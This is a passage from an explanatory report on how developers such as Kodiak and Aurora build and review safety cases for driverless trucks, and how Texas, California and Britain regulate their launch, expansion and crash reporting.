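| Lane closed for roadworks | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.02 |
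| Person on foot in the lane | 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 in 5 | 0.08 |
| Total | | | | 0.13 |

People on foot are by far the rarest hazard here, but they account for more than half of the fatal crashes. Engineers can therefore use the table to decide what to work on first, and Smith thinks this use during development may matter even more than the final estimate.

The first column is fairly easy to fill in from road data. At the assumed rate, Kodiak's 3.5 million supervised highway miles would include about 3,500 encounters with stalled vehicles, enough to estimate their frequency with a typical error of about 2%.

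The chance of a collision is much harder to support. By the rule of three, showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million encounters without a collision, or 3 billion road miles. Even if the truck had passed all 3,500 stalled vehicles without the safety driver's help, the upper bound would be about 1 in 1,170. Using that figure in the sum gives 17 fatal crashes per 100 million miles from stalled vehicles alone. Almost all the evidence that the rate is 0.02 rather than 17 would have to come from outside road testing, probably mostly from simulation.

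Dividing the risk into scenarios doesn't reduce the driving needed to measure it. Showing that the truck hits fewer than 1 in 5,000 of the people on foot it encounters takes 15,000 encounters, which again means 3 billion miles. But engineers can use the scenarios to decide which encounters to stage on a track or simulate.

They can also split a collision into steps. Suppose the truck recognises 1 in 10,000 stalled vehicles late and hits 1 in 100 of those, which again gives one collision in a million encounters. Supporting the first figure takes 30,000 encounters, or 30 million road miles, a hundredth of the driving needed to support the one-in-a-million figure directly. Supporting the second takes 300 late recognitions without a collision, which engineers can simulate.

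The saving depends on testing the second step in the conditions that cause the first. If engineers simulate late recognition on dry roads, the truck may hit 1 in 100 stalled vehicles. But in real driving, the truck might recognize vehicles late mostly in heavy spray, when it also takes longer to stop, and there it might hit 1 in 10. Stalled vehicles would then add 0.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles instead of 0.02, even though the engineers had measured both steps carefully.

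An estimate of the chance that a collision kills someone has a similar weakness if it comes from records of human crashes. Many human drivers who hit a stopped vehicle brake first, even if late, whereas software that never recognises the vehicle doesn't brake at all, so more of its collisions would be fatal.

### What happens when evidence is missing

Smith says that Kodiak's assessment uses Bayesian methods, so that a lack of evidence counts against the truck. A simple example shows how this can work. If engineers start by treating every possible collision chance as equally plausible, their average estimate after n encounters without a collision is

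1/(n + 2)

The estimate is 1 in 2 with no encounters, about 1 in 3,500 after 3,500 encounters, and about 1 in a million after a million. A scenario that engineers have barely tested therefore accounts for most of the total until they test it more, which discourages them from ignoring it.

This protection disappears if the engineers start out optimistic. Suppose they trust the truck's sensors so much that they begin as if the truck had already passed a million stalled vehicles safely. Their estimate of its failure rate is then about one in a million, even if they never run a test.

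Smith doesn't give Kodiak's starting assumptions, its estimated crash rate or the range of uncertainty around that rate. He says the company compares its estimate with human baselines it established with leading transport research centres, but he doesn't give the baselines either. Outsiders can see that the method is sensible, but they can't check its results.

They would also need to know which crashes the assessment covers. In its annual report, Kodiak describes it as a way to quantify "behavioral safety risks", which come from how the truck drives. A fair comparison with human-driven trucks also has to include crashes caused by failed brakes or steering, because the human benchmark includes them.

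### The scenarios nobody has listed

The sum also needs a term for scenarios that engineers haven't thought of. Suppose that over 3.5 million miles, a developer has seen seven kinds of dangerous surprise exactly once each. The Good-Turing estimate of the rate at which new kinds appear is then 2 per million miles, or 200 per 100 million.

If 1 in 1,000 of these new surprises leads to a fatal crash, they add 0.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, more than the four listed scenarios combined. If 1 in 100 does, they add 2, about twice the benchmark. The decision can therefore depend on this fraction, which nobody can look up because the truck hasn't encountered these surprises yet.

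A developer could estimate the chance that a surprise leads to a fatal crash by setting aside recorded surprises that its engineers never see, then replaying them with the finished software. If the software handled 300 of them without a fatal crash, the upper bound on that chance would be 1 in 100. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 surprises without a fatal crash. Both bounds would hold only if the recorded surprises resembled the ones still to come.

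Aurora's division of scenarios into known and unknown, safe and unsafe, comes from ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Engineers have to discover an unknown hazard before they can make it safe, either by improving the truck or by keeping the truck away from the hazard, as Aurora does with icy roads. Calculating a hazard's risk doesn't make the hazard safe, though it may show that the hazard was never very dangerous.

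Smith says the risk assessment deals with known hazards and BreakPoint finds unknown ones. But the error that BreakPoint found in judging the speed of stalled vehicles was a new way of mishandling a known hazard. Kodiak's annual report uses stalled vehicles as its example of something it counts. A search can combine errors and traffic in ways nobody imagined, but only with objects that someone has already modelled.

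People also create scenarios that are not on the list. Correa Jullian, Cohen D'Agostino and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Vehicle Safety*, combine traditional and newer methods of identifying hazards to study how people, from safety drivers to remote operators, interact with heavy automated trucks. A list of only traffic situations would miss a remote worker who clears the wrong truck to rejoin the highway.

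### From a claim to a test result

A safety case also has to cover what an estimated crash rate doesn't show, such as whether mechanics will replace a worn brake and whether engineers will load the right software. It starts with a broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test.

Aurora (2022) said its safety case for trucks with an operator at the wheel had about 200 claims. The case for trucks without an operator had almost 500, and the case for driverless trucks that customers own and operate had about 550. Most of the increase comes from removing the operator, because the company then has to account for everything the operator would have done.

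Aurora groups its claims under five principles. The truck has to drive proficiently, fail safely, keep improving and withstand threats such as cyberattacks, and the company has to be trustworthy. The table traces one claim down to a test. The first two rows paraphrase Aurora's framework, and the rest are invented.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The truck is acceptably safe to operate on public roads |
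| Principle | It drives proficiently when everything is working |
| Narrower claim | It avoids stationary vehicles in its lane |
| Testable claim | On a wet road at 65 mph, it recognises a stationary car from at least 600 feet away |
| Evidence | In 3,000 recorded approaches, it never recognised the car later than that |

The argument consists of the reasons each row supports the one above it. Here, the test puts the upper bound on late recognition at 1 in 1,000 stalled vehicles. Since the truck meets 100,000 stalled vehicles in 100 million miles, it could recognise up to 100 of them late. The engineers therefore need more evidence about how the truck brakes or changes lanes when it recognises a stalled vehicle late.

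If the recordings used in a test contain no motorcycles or overturned trailers, a truck can pass the test perfectly without supporting the claim that it avoids stationary vehicles. The claim also requires a reason to think that a truck that recognises cars will recognise motorcycles and overturned trailers. A reviewer who checks only that every claim has a test result attached will miss this.

The claims at the bottom of the structure are important enough that Aurora worked with other members of the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, on guidance about them. Aurora's *Guiding the Industry* describes these "lowest-level claims" as detailed, testable statements that developers must back with hard evidence.

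Some evidence concerns the company's procedures instead of the truck. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* includes internal audits that check whether staff follow those procedures, and says a safety case needs both kinds of evidence. A truck can fail to stop in time because its software brakes too late or because mechanics skipped a brake inspection, so testing the truck or auditing the inspections alone isn't enough.

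UL 4600 is a voluntary standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, including driverless vehicles. It helps developers and reviewers check whether a safety case covers the right subjects, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles, so two developers can follow it and still accept very different risks. Meeting UL 4600 is therefore useful evidence that a safety case is thorough, but it doesn't show whether the truck is safer than a human driver.

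### Closing the case

Aurora assigns each claim to a team that must produce evidence for it. The company closes the claim once the truck has passed the relevant tests and the team has updated the evidence. If the truck fails, Aurora can fix the problem, reduce the risk another way, or accept the risk. The Safety Review Board, a group of Aurora's own senior leaders, decides whether to accept a risk.

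"Closing" a safety case therefore means that the company has dealt with every claim to its own satisfaction, though the truck may not have passed every test.

Some risk always remains, so a board has to be able to accept it. But many small risks can add up. If the board accepted 20 of them on different days, each adding 0.02 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the total would be 0.4, or about two-fifths of the interstate benchmark. Aurora's board reviews the company's outstanding risks together in a Global Risk Review, which could reveal this if someone estimates the total.

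The board can approve the launch plan, approve it with restrictions or postpone it. A restriction such as Aurora's early rule against driverless operation in rain lets a developer launch without claiming more than it has shown.

Aurora says it must complete the safety case before driverless trucks can start on a route. It also compares the truck's performance with a level it has set as acceptable, but its safety report doesn't say what that level is. The launch process also takes business and legal risks into account, as any company's would, but readers can't tell from the report how the board would treat a launch that was commercially urgent and only just safe enough.

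Waymo combines several methods, including hazard analysis, simulated deployments and reconstructed crashes. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) describes a separate check on the safety case itself, the Case Credibility Assessment. Reviewers consider whether the arguments and evidence are credible and check how the company has put them into practice.

Separating arguments from evidence is useful because one can be weak even when the other is strong. Ten thousand successful daytime runs may be excellent evidence, but an argument about night driving that relies on them is weak. A simulation of night driving is more relevant, but it is poor evidence if nobody has checked the simulated cameras against real ones.

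Waymo also repeats its assessment when it enters a new city or adds a new vehicle. Even so, its cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, three years after it published this method. Waymo's overall crash record is good, so the method may still be useful, but these incidents show that a company with an elaborate safety process can approve a service with a serious weakness.

### Kodiak's new safety report

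Kodiak published its first safety self-assessment in 2020. Its founders promised to explain how they would prove "mathematically and in plain English" that a driverless truck was safe (FreightWaves' *Kodiak Robotics details safety profile of self-driving technology*).

Kodiak published its next safety report on 1 December 2026. CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026) reports that the company had 10 trucks in 2020, each with a safety driver, and that before the end of 2026 it planned to haul freight for IKEA on Interstate 45 with nobody in the cab. Kodiak said it would start only once the whole safety case was complete.

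Kodiak AI has completed one driverless safety case, for its industrial service in the Permian Basin. By the end of September, 37 customer-owned trucks there had done about 58,000 hours of paid driverless work. Kodiak uses a separate safety case for each operating environment, but it builds the highway case on the industrial one.

The Permian trucks have tested Kodiak's operations centre and its procedures for running trucks with nobody aboard, and those lessons should be useful on the highway too. But the trucks drive at low speed, so they provide little evidence about whether the software can recognise a stalled car early enough at 65 mph.

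The 58,000 hours are also too few to prove that the hardware is reliable. Even with no dangerous steering failures in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about one per 19,000 hours. The usual target for the most serious hazards is one per 100 million hours.

### What 99% ready means

Like Kodiak, Aurora published an Autonomy Readiness Measure as it approached launch:

| Developer | Date | Readiness |
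|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Mid-January 2024 | 93% |
| Aurora | End of October 2024 | 97% |
| Kodiak | February 2026 | 84% |
| Kodiak | April 2026 | 86% |
| Kodiak | July 2026 | 91% |
| Kodiak | End of August 2026 | 93% |
| Kodiak | End of October 2026 | 99% |

The measure counts finished claims and evidence, so 99% isn't the probability that the truck is safe. At 99%, a safety case with 500 claims still has five unfinished, and the truck could be unfit to launch if one of those is the claim that it can see stopped vehicles at night.

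When the measure stood at 93%, Kodiak AI said the remaining work was mostly final verification and validation, which checks that the truck meets its requirements and performs safely in use. Some of the results most likely to change the launch decision were therefore still to come.

Reaching 100% would show that Kodiak had completed its safety case, but not how strong the evidence was, because a claim supported by 30 successful tests may count as much as one supported by 30,000.

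A rising percentage can also misrepresent progress. Suppose engineers have completed 480 of 500 claims, or 96%, when they discover a hazard that requires 25 new ones. The measure should fall to 91% even though the company now understands its truck better, which gives a developer that reports the figure to investors every month a reason to dislike such discoveries.

The measure is also a poor guide to timing. Aurora was at 93% in January 2024 (Aurora, 2024), took more than nine months to reach 97%, and launched six months after that. Kodiak went from 93% to 99% in two months. Kodiak may have worked faster, or the two companies may count differently.

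Aurora also measured how often its trucks completed a commercial load between Dallas and Houston without support on site. In late 2024, it put this at over 80% and expected about 90% at launch. This mainly measures how useful the service is, because a truck that pulls over safely and waits for a technician counts against it. But if one load in ten needs help on site, many trucks may spend time stopped beside fast traffic, so the safety case must also cover those stops.

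### How a complete case can be wrong

A team that has to find evidence for a claim tends to look for reasons to believe it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved had assumed all along that the Nimrod was safe.

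Defenders of safety cases can reply that going without one is usually worse, because a developer that doesn't write down its reasoning is just as likely to fool itself, and nobody can find the mistake later. That is a good reason to have a safety case, but the company still needs people whose job is to look for flaws in it.

It could test the reviewers as it would test a search program, by planting errors. If they catch only 6 of 10 claims deliberately supported with bad evidence, they probably miss many real mistakes too.

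Reviewers should also check whether apparently separate pieces of evidence depend on the same assumption. A safety case might cite a simulation study, a risk assessment and a set of reconstructed crashes, all of which show that the truck avoids stalled cars. If all three use the same model of the truck's sensors, an error in that model could make all of them wrong.

Missing scenarios are harder to deal with because there is no claim for a reviewer to inspect. Publishing the list would let road workers, police officers and truck drivers point out what engineers had forgotten. Aurora partly did this in 2021, when it published the top four levels of claims in its Safety Case Framework. An outsider could use these to suggest a missing subject, but would need the lower levels and the test results to judge whether Aurora had dealt with it properly.

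Deadlines add another pressure, especially when money is short. While working towards its year-end launch, Kodiak reported $120.7 million in cash and securities at the end of 2025 and free cash flow of minus $34 million for the final quarter (Kodiak AI, 2026). At that rate, the money would last less than 11 months unless the company raised more.

None of this shows that Kodiak has cut corners. A target date can help a company get the staff and equipment it needs to finish its tests, and Kodiak says it won't launch with an incomplete case. But its own managers decide when a claim is complete. If a test fails two weeks before the deadline, they could delay the launch, restrict where the truck drives or decide that they already have enough evidence.

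A developer can make a failure much harder to explain away by deciding in advance which results would delay the launch. For example, its board could require 3,000 staged encounters with stopped vehicles and agree to postpone the launch if the truck hits even one.

### What Aurora's outside review covered

The developer writes the safety case, judges the evidence and profits from the launch. This arrangement is practical because nobody else knows the truck so well. A developer also has a lot to lose from a fatal crash, but TuSimple still ran a truck that could obey an old steering command, so outside reviewers are useful.

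Aurora hired Edge Case, a safety-engineering company, to review its safety case in the first quarter of 2026. The review took three months. Edge Case looked at the structure of the entire case and at a sample of claims it chose itself. It compared Aurora's work with UL 4600, ISO 26262 and other industry guidance, and with safety elements set out by NHTSA.

Edge Case concluded that the safety case was well structured, in line with industry best practice and actively maintained. These findings count in Aurora's favour, especially because the reviewers had broad access to the company's systems and staff. Edge Case also said it had confirmed that hard facts backed Aurora's safety claims, but it reviewed a sample of the evidence, which can't fully support such a broad statement.

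Suppose the reviewers had picked 60 of the 500 claims at random and found that the evidence supported every one. At 95% confidence, they still couldn't rule out more than 20 unsupported claims among the rest. Reviewers might do better by choosing the claims they thought would be most dangerous if wrong, but then they couldn't use this calculation to judge the others.

The review also came too late to play a part in Aurora's decision to start driverless service in spring 2025. It came before the company launched its second-generation trucks without an observer in July 2026, but the announcement doesn't say whether the review covered those trucks.

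Edge Case is not fully independent of Aurora either. Aurora pays it, and Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on its board of directors. Edge Case says he has no role in selecting projects or influencing its reports. Even if that is true, the reviewers know that a director of their company runs the business they are judging.

Torc, another truck developer, describes a more extensive outside assessment, in which a third party is supposed to judge the framework, the argument and the quality of the evidence for each claim. Checking every claim takes longer than checking a sample, but it could find a single bad claim that a sample would probably miss.

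Edge Case's announcement about Aurora doesn't say how many claims the reviewers sampled, which ones they chose or whether they found any problems. Aurora could publish those details without revealing its software. Publishing the weakest claim the reviewers found, and what the company did about it, would help even more.

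## Who checks the decision, and what happens after launch?

When Aurora began driverless service in spring 2025, no government agency had to approve its safety case. Paccar was the outside party that changed the launch, asking two weeks later for a person in the driver's seat. Texas has since introduced an authorisation requirement, and California has opened its roads to heavy autonomous trucks under much more demanding rules. Neither state can learn a truck's fatal crash rate in advance, so a lot depends on how fast a developer expands and what would make it stop.

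### Federal law lets the maker certify the truck

American vehicle makers certify their own products. According to the California Code of Regulations, nobody may sell a motor vehicle for use on public roads unless its manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards or has an exemption. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights but include no driving test for software, so a truck can meet them all and still fail to recognise a stopped car.

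NHTSA mostly acts after launch, by investigating defects and overseeing recalls. FMCSA regulates the companies that run trucks. It delayed driverless freight for a while by refusing the beacon exemption, but that dispute was about parked trucks. *US Grants Safety Feature Exemption For Self-Driving Trucks* (Hayek, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation announced a framework in April 2025 to remove regulatory barriers and move towards a single national standard. In the meantime, the states decide what a developer must do before it removes the human from the cab.

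### Texas asks for a signed statement

Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed an authorisation to carry goods or passengers commercially in Texas without a human driver. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, an applicant supplies its contact details, a description of its vehicles and a written statement. The statement has to confirm that each vehicle:

- can obey traffic law
- has a recording device
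- complies with federal law
- can reach a minimal risk condition if its automated driving system fails
- has a registration and title
- has insurance

The applicant also certifies that the state's Department of Public Safety has a plan telling emergency crews how to deal with the vehicle.

The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles "shall approve" the application if it is complete. The statute requires no minimum mileage, test results or safety case. The authorisation is free and never expires, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. It identifies who is responsible for a truck, which is useful after a crash. But an official who doubted that the truck could detect a stalled car at night would have little basis for refusing authorisation.

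The department can step in later if a vehicle is unsafe and its driving has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It must first give the company notice and a reasonable time to correct the problem. If the company doesn't certify a correction, the department can restrict or suspend the authorisation, but the company can ask for a review before that takes effect and then demand a hearing. If the hearing doesn't take place within 60 days of the final decision, the authorisation comes back automatically. The department can suspend an authorisation immediately only if the company fails to keep its paperwork up to date.

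Police can still enforce traffic law. In *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026), the Texas DMV invites the public to report serious safety concerns online, but says it is unlikely to act on anything below the serious-injury threshold. A truck that drives through an empty work zone might not meet that threshold, although the same mistake could kill someone if people were there.

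### California asks for miles and a safety case

California kept heavy autonomous trucks off its roads until 28 April 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill against driverless heavy trucks in 2023, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles had been working on rules to lift its own ban since then (Mishra (2026)). The rules are in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, and they take a truck developer through three permits:

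| Permit | Safety driver | Test miles needed before applying |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised testing | Required | None on California roads |
| Driverless testing | Not required | 500,000 with a safety driver |
| Deployment (service outside the testing programme) | Not required | The same 500,000, plus 500,000 without a safety driver |

At each stage, the developer must drive at least 100,000 of the miles in California, in the operating domain it wants to use. It can drive the rest in other states if it gives California the same reports about them.

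Aurora had driven about half a million miles without a safety driver by October 2026. A clean record over that distance would provide almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes. It would provide more evidence about common faults, because a fault that occurs every 167,000 miles on average has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Driving half a million miles doesn't guarantee a permit, even though the rules set no maximum number of crashes or failures. To approve deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk", and it must judge for itself how much risk is reasonable.

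The developer also has to describe its safety case, including how it deals with hardware faults, hazards that arise when nothing has broken, cyberattacks and daily operations. For deployment, it must sign its reports under penalty of perjury, and the DMV can consult outside experts. A regulator therefore has a chance to find a bad argument before launch, a chance nobody has in Texas. But the rules require a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, which may omit the test results a reviewer would most want to check.

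Developers must also hand over a year of operating records, including crashes, system failures and hard braking. If a safety driver takes over because of a system failure, the company has to report it even if a simulation shows that nothing would have happened. But the company decides whether there was a failure. The rules define one as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably, and engineers could disagree about whether a late lane change counts.

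The definition of hard braking seems better suited to cars. To meet it, a truck has to slow at more than 5 metres per second squared (about 16.4 feet per second squared) for at least half a second. The federal braking standard requires a loaded tractor to average only 15.5 feet per second squared. A heavily loaded truck could therefore brake about as hard as it can to avoid a collision without triggering a report.

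### The first permits and the Teamsters' lawsuit

In August 2026 the DMV gave Aurora and Kodiak its first heavy-truck permits, both for supervised testing. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Kodiak was running a handful of trucks, mostly around its Mountain View office. The trucks can't test on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless they are taking a direct route between destinations.

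On 5 August, days before the DMV issued the permits, Teamsters California, part of a union that represents many truck drivers, asked the Alameda Superior Court to repeal the rules. The union argues that the DMV avoided its duty to study and publish the economic impact of driverless heavy trucks, and did not properly weigh the risk to other road users. A judge could agree with the first argument without deciding whether the trucks are safe. Repealing the rules would presumably restore the old ban, so a procedural mistake by the DMV could still keep Aurora and Kodiak off California's roads.

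### Britain's approval system

Britain has also chosen approval in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The government must also write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than the average human record, which includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

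The Act makes a named company responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. The company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds required information. The Act also provides for government inspectors who investigate what went wrong in incidents, without assigning blame. Neither the Texas statute nor California's rules create such inspectors.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the approval system depends on detailed regulations. The government says it aims to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. Until then, there is little to show how strictly British officials would apply the standard to a heavy truck, or how much evidence they would accept in place of road miles.

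### Is approval worth the delay?

Safety groups object that developers judge their own trucks in private. The Truck Safety Coalition complained to FMCSA that driverless trucks were being tested in interstate commerce with "such a scarcity of information" (Land Line). Todd Spencer, president of the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, said the industry "fights tooth and nail against even minimal transparency and accountability".

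The Teamsters want more than disclosure. Hayek reports that the union backed a Nevada bill to require a trained human operator in every commercial vehicle over 26,000 pounds. The bill passed the state Senate but failed in the Assembly. The union's case was partly about jobs. Such a law would keep a person in the cab however good the safety evidence became.

Developers welcomed California's rules, perhaps because the alternative was a ban. Kodiak's Don Burnette called them "a major unlock for freight innovation" in Lockridge's (2026) *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*. Kodiak also said the rules provided clarity while maintaining oversight, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. But CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that the state, home to several developers, had lost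 considerable ground to Texas and Arizona. The more serious consequence of delay is that human drivers keep having crashes that a safer truck would avoid.

A rough calculation compares the risks of delaying and launching. Suppose human-driven trucks have 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, an illustrative round figure, and 1,000 driverless trucks would cover 225 million miles a year. Human drivers would have about 3.4 fatal crashes over that distance. If the driverless trucks had half the human rate, delaying their launch by a year would result in about 1.7 additional fatal crashes. If they had ten times the human rate, a year of service would result in about 30 more fatal crashes than human drivers would have.

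On these figures, a year-long review that always caught the bad truck would be worth the delay if the chance of the truck being that bad were above about 5%. The break-even chance should be higher in practice, because reviewers can miss problems and a company whose trucks kept killing people would presumably stop them long before the year ended.

Developers can also reply that a delay now pushes back all later deployment. Aurora expects to have 30,000 driverless trucks by 2030. If each drove 225,000 miles a year, halving the fatal crash rate would avoid about 50 fatal crashes annually, so pushing the whole schedule back a year could mean that many more fatal crashes. This is a good argument for a quick review but not for skipping it, because 30,000 trucks would do enormous harm if they drove worse than humans.

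California gives its DMV 30 business days to say whether a deployment application is complete, and another 30 to list any deficiencies. The driving takes longer, since ten trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year would need a year to cover the million miles required before deployment.

### Expanding in stages

A developer that doesn't know its crash rate can limit the damage by starting with few trucks. The table compares a truck that matches the illustrative benchmark with one that is ten times worse:

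| Driverless miles | Expected fatal crashes, truck at the benchmark | Expected fatal crashes, truck ten times worse | Chance that the worse truck has had at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.0075 | 0.075 | 7% |
| 2 million | 0.03 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 10 million | 0.15 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 50 million | 0.75 | 7.5 | More than 99% |
| 225 million | 3.4 | 34 | Almost certain |

A 500,000-mile pilot with the worse truck will probably hurt few people, mainly because the pilot is small. It also has a 93% chance of ending without a fatal crash, so a developer that treats that result as permission to build 1,000 trucks has misunderstood it.

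Small fleets also give engineers time to react. If a fleet drives 225 million miles a year and its trucks are ten times worse than the benchmark, it will have two fatal crashes about every three weeks. If investigators needed a month to find the cause of the first crash, another would probably happen before they finished, unless the company parked the trucks. A fleet of 20 such trucks would have only about a 5% chance of a fatal crash in a month.

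Aurora had around 20 trucks on the road in October 2026, according to Hayek, and expected to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. Land Line reports that Aurora expected its production to reach 20 trucks a week in early December. If 200 trucks each drove 225,000 miles a year, they would take about four days to match all of Aurora's driverless mileage up to October. At 55,000 miles a year, the average for a combination truck, they would take less than three weeks. The company would then learn much faster, but it would also expose the public to any undiscovered fault much faster.

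### Deciding in advance when to stop

Fatal crashes are too rare to be the main signal for stopping driverless operation. A developer can track more common events, such as minor collisions or near misses, and decide before launch how many would make it park the trucks.

In an invented example, a developer expects 10 serious near misses per million miles and wants to know if the rate doubles. It decides to stop if it sees 16 or more in a million miles. If the true rate is still 10, it will stop by mistake about 5% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 20, it will stop about 84% of the time. At the illustrative benchmark rate for fatal crashes, it would need about 670 million miles to get an equally clear answer.

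Testing the data repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the fleet drives a million miles a month and the developer applies a standard 5% test to each month's new data, a truck whose near-miss rate never changes has a 46% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in a year. False alarms build up more slowly if the developer tests a running total, because each test includes the old data. Even so, testing a running total at ten evenly spaced points raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 19%.

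The developer could raise its monthly limit from 16 near misses to 20. That would lower the chance of a false alarm over the year to about 4%, but it would also lower the chance of noticing a doubled rate within the first month from 84% to 53%.

A sequential test allows the developer to look as often as it likes. After k near misses in m million miles, it calculates how much better a rate of 20 explains the data than a rate of 10:

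L = 2^k × e^(−10m)

Each near miss doubles L, and each mile without one reduces it slightly. The developer stops the trucks if L reaches 20. When the true rate is 10, the chance that L ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, even if the developer checks after every event for years. The developer would stop the trucks after 8 near misses in the first 250,000 miles, or 19 in the first million. If the rate had doubled from the start, the stop would come after a little under a million miles on average.

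A developer should accept more false alarms than a scientist testing a theory would, because a false alarm costs some freight revenue while the trucks are parked, but a missed one can kill people. Managers who have parked the fleet for three false alarms may be tempted to relax the rule, though, and a limit is hard to trust if the company can change it after seeing the data.

Some events should stop the trucks even if they happen only once, such as a truck hitting a stationary vehicle in clear weather without braking. A low count of near misses also doesn't protect against errors that produce no near misses.

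### Crash reports and recalls

NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Companies must report the most serious crashes, such as fatal ones, within five days. California wants a full copy of the federal report for any crash during testing in the state, and can ask for video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before the crash.

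The public record for driverless highway trucks is still very short. Aurora claimed no collisions "attributed" to its system in a little over 250,000 driverless miles, up to January 2026. To count the crashes that Aurora blames on other people, an outsider would have to search the federal reports and separate driverless trips from supervised ones, which is harder because some driverless trucks carried an observer in the driver's seat. TuSimple's crash in Tucson is better known, but that truck had a safety driver aboard.

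Even 500,000 miles without a crash of any kind would be unremarkable. Combination trucks nationally have 1.34 police-reported crashes per million miles, and at that rate a human-driven fleet has about a 51% chance of covering that distance without one. The rate on interstates is probably lower, which would make a crash-free record even less surprising.

Crash reports can reveal a pattern before anyone is badly hurt. NHTSA opened an investigation of Avride, which develops self-driving cars, on 6 May 2026, after identifying 16 crashes in Texas, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow or stationary vehicles, and hit objects partly blocking the lane, and the worst injury was minor. Avride said its incident rate had fallen steadily relative to distance driven, but in August it recalled 223 vehicles to replace software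 that could change lanes or merge without keeping a safe distance (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*).

Federal oversight worked there, but the recall came three and a half months after the investigation opened. A fleet growing by 20 trucks a week would add about 300 in that time. The company therefore needs its own stopping rule, since it sees its logs within hours or days.

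California's DMV can move faster than that, immediately suspending a permit or requiring a safety driver if it finds an imminent hazard. Kelety reported that a spokesperson used the phrase "imminent hazard" when the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways in November 2026. The DMV can also suspend deployed vehicles whose automated driving system is under an open federal recall. For less urgent problems, it can limit a fleet's size, its hours or the weather it drives in, so it can more easily respond to weak evidence without shutting a company down.

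### Clearing new software, routes and weather

Once California has approved a deployment, the developer needs an amended permit to:

- add a new area or type of road
- drive on different days or at different hours
- remove a restriction, such as a ban on driving in rain
- add a different make or model of truck
- raise the top speed by more than 15 mph

Each application needs an updated safety case and 250,000 test miles, at least 50,000 of them in California.

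Routine software updates are not on the list of changes that need approval. A company needs approval to run its trucks an hour later, but it can replace the software that recognises pedestrians without it. The DMV can suspend a permit if vehicles have autonomous functions that the company never disclosed, but an update may change how well a truck drives without adding a function. The speed rule also lets a company go from 40 to 55 mph without an amendment, although this gives the truck 89% more kinetic energy.

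If every fix needed 250,000 miles of testing and a new permit, trucks would keep driving with known faults for months. California requires companies to certify that they will update their systems when safety requires it. A middle course would be to let companies install updates freely but make them tell the DMV about any update that affects how the truck detects hazards, brakes or steers, and include the results of the tests they ran before installing it.

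Texas requires less. A company must report a material change in its paperwork within 30 days, but the statute doesn't require new approval before its trucks drive on another highway or in rain. Aurora itself decides when its trucks are ready for either.

A careful developer would replay old failures with the new software, test it with safety drivers and then install it on a few driverless trucks before the rest. That last step is slow. Ten trucks that each drive 225,000 miles a year need more than five months to cover a million miles, about the distance needed to detect a doubled rate of near misses in the earlier example. A company that updates its software every month would replace each version long before its test ended. Most of the evidence for an update therefore has to come from simulation and supervised driving, as it did for the original launch.

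### What outsiders can inspect

| Information | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | Published, with some details removed |
| Federal recall reports | Published, including the company's account of the defect |
| California test mileage, system failures and hard braking | Filed monthly; a redacted version may be available under public records law |
| California safety-case descriptions | The same, after the company marks what it considers confidential |
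| Plans for emergency crews in California | Published by the company |
| Driverless mileage in Texas | Whatever the company announces |

The removed details can be important. In The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, the federal report describes in Waymo's words how a pickup's trailer struck a stopped car in Atlanta, but the day and street names are blank. Tesla withheld more from its report on a Florida crash that killed three people while a driver-assistance system was in use. It withheld both the software version and the crash description as confidential business information, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, killing three*. If a truck developer did the same, outsiders could not tell whether crashes on different highways involved the same software.

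Companies have a fair claim to protect their designs, and competitors would read anything they published. But a rival would probably gain little from knowing which software release the trucks were running or how far the fleet had driven.

The lack of public mileage data is the easiest problem to fix. Outsiders can find Aurora's reported crashes in Texas but have to rely on the company for its mileage, so nobody can calculate an independent crash rate in the state where most driverless highway freight runs. California already requires companies to report each test vehicle's autonomous miles monthly, listing supervised and driverless miles separately. Texas could ask for the same figures without delaying launches.
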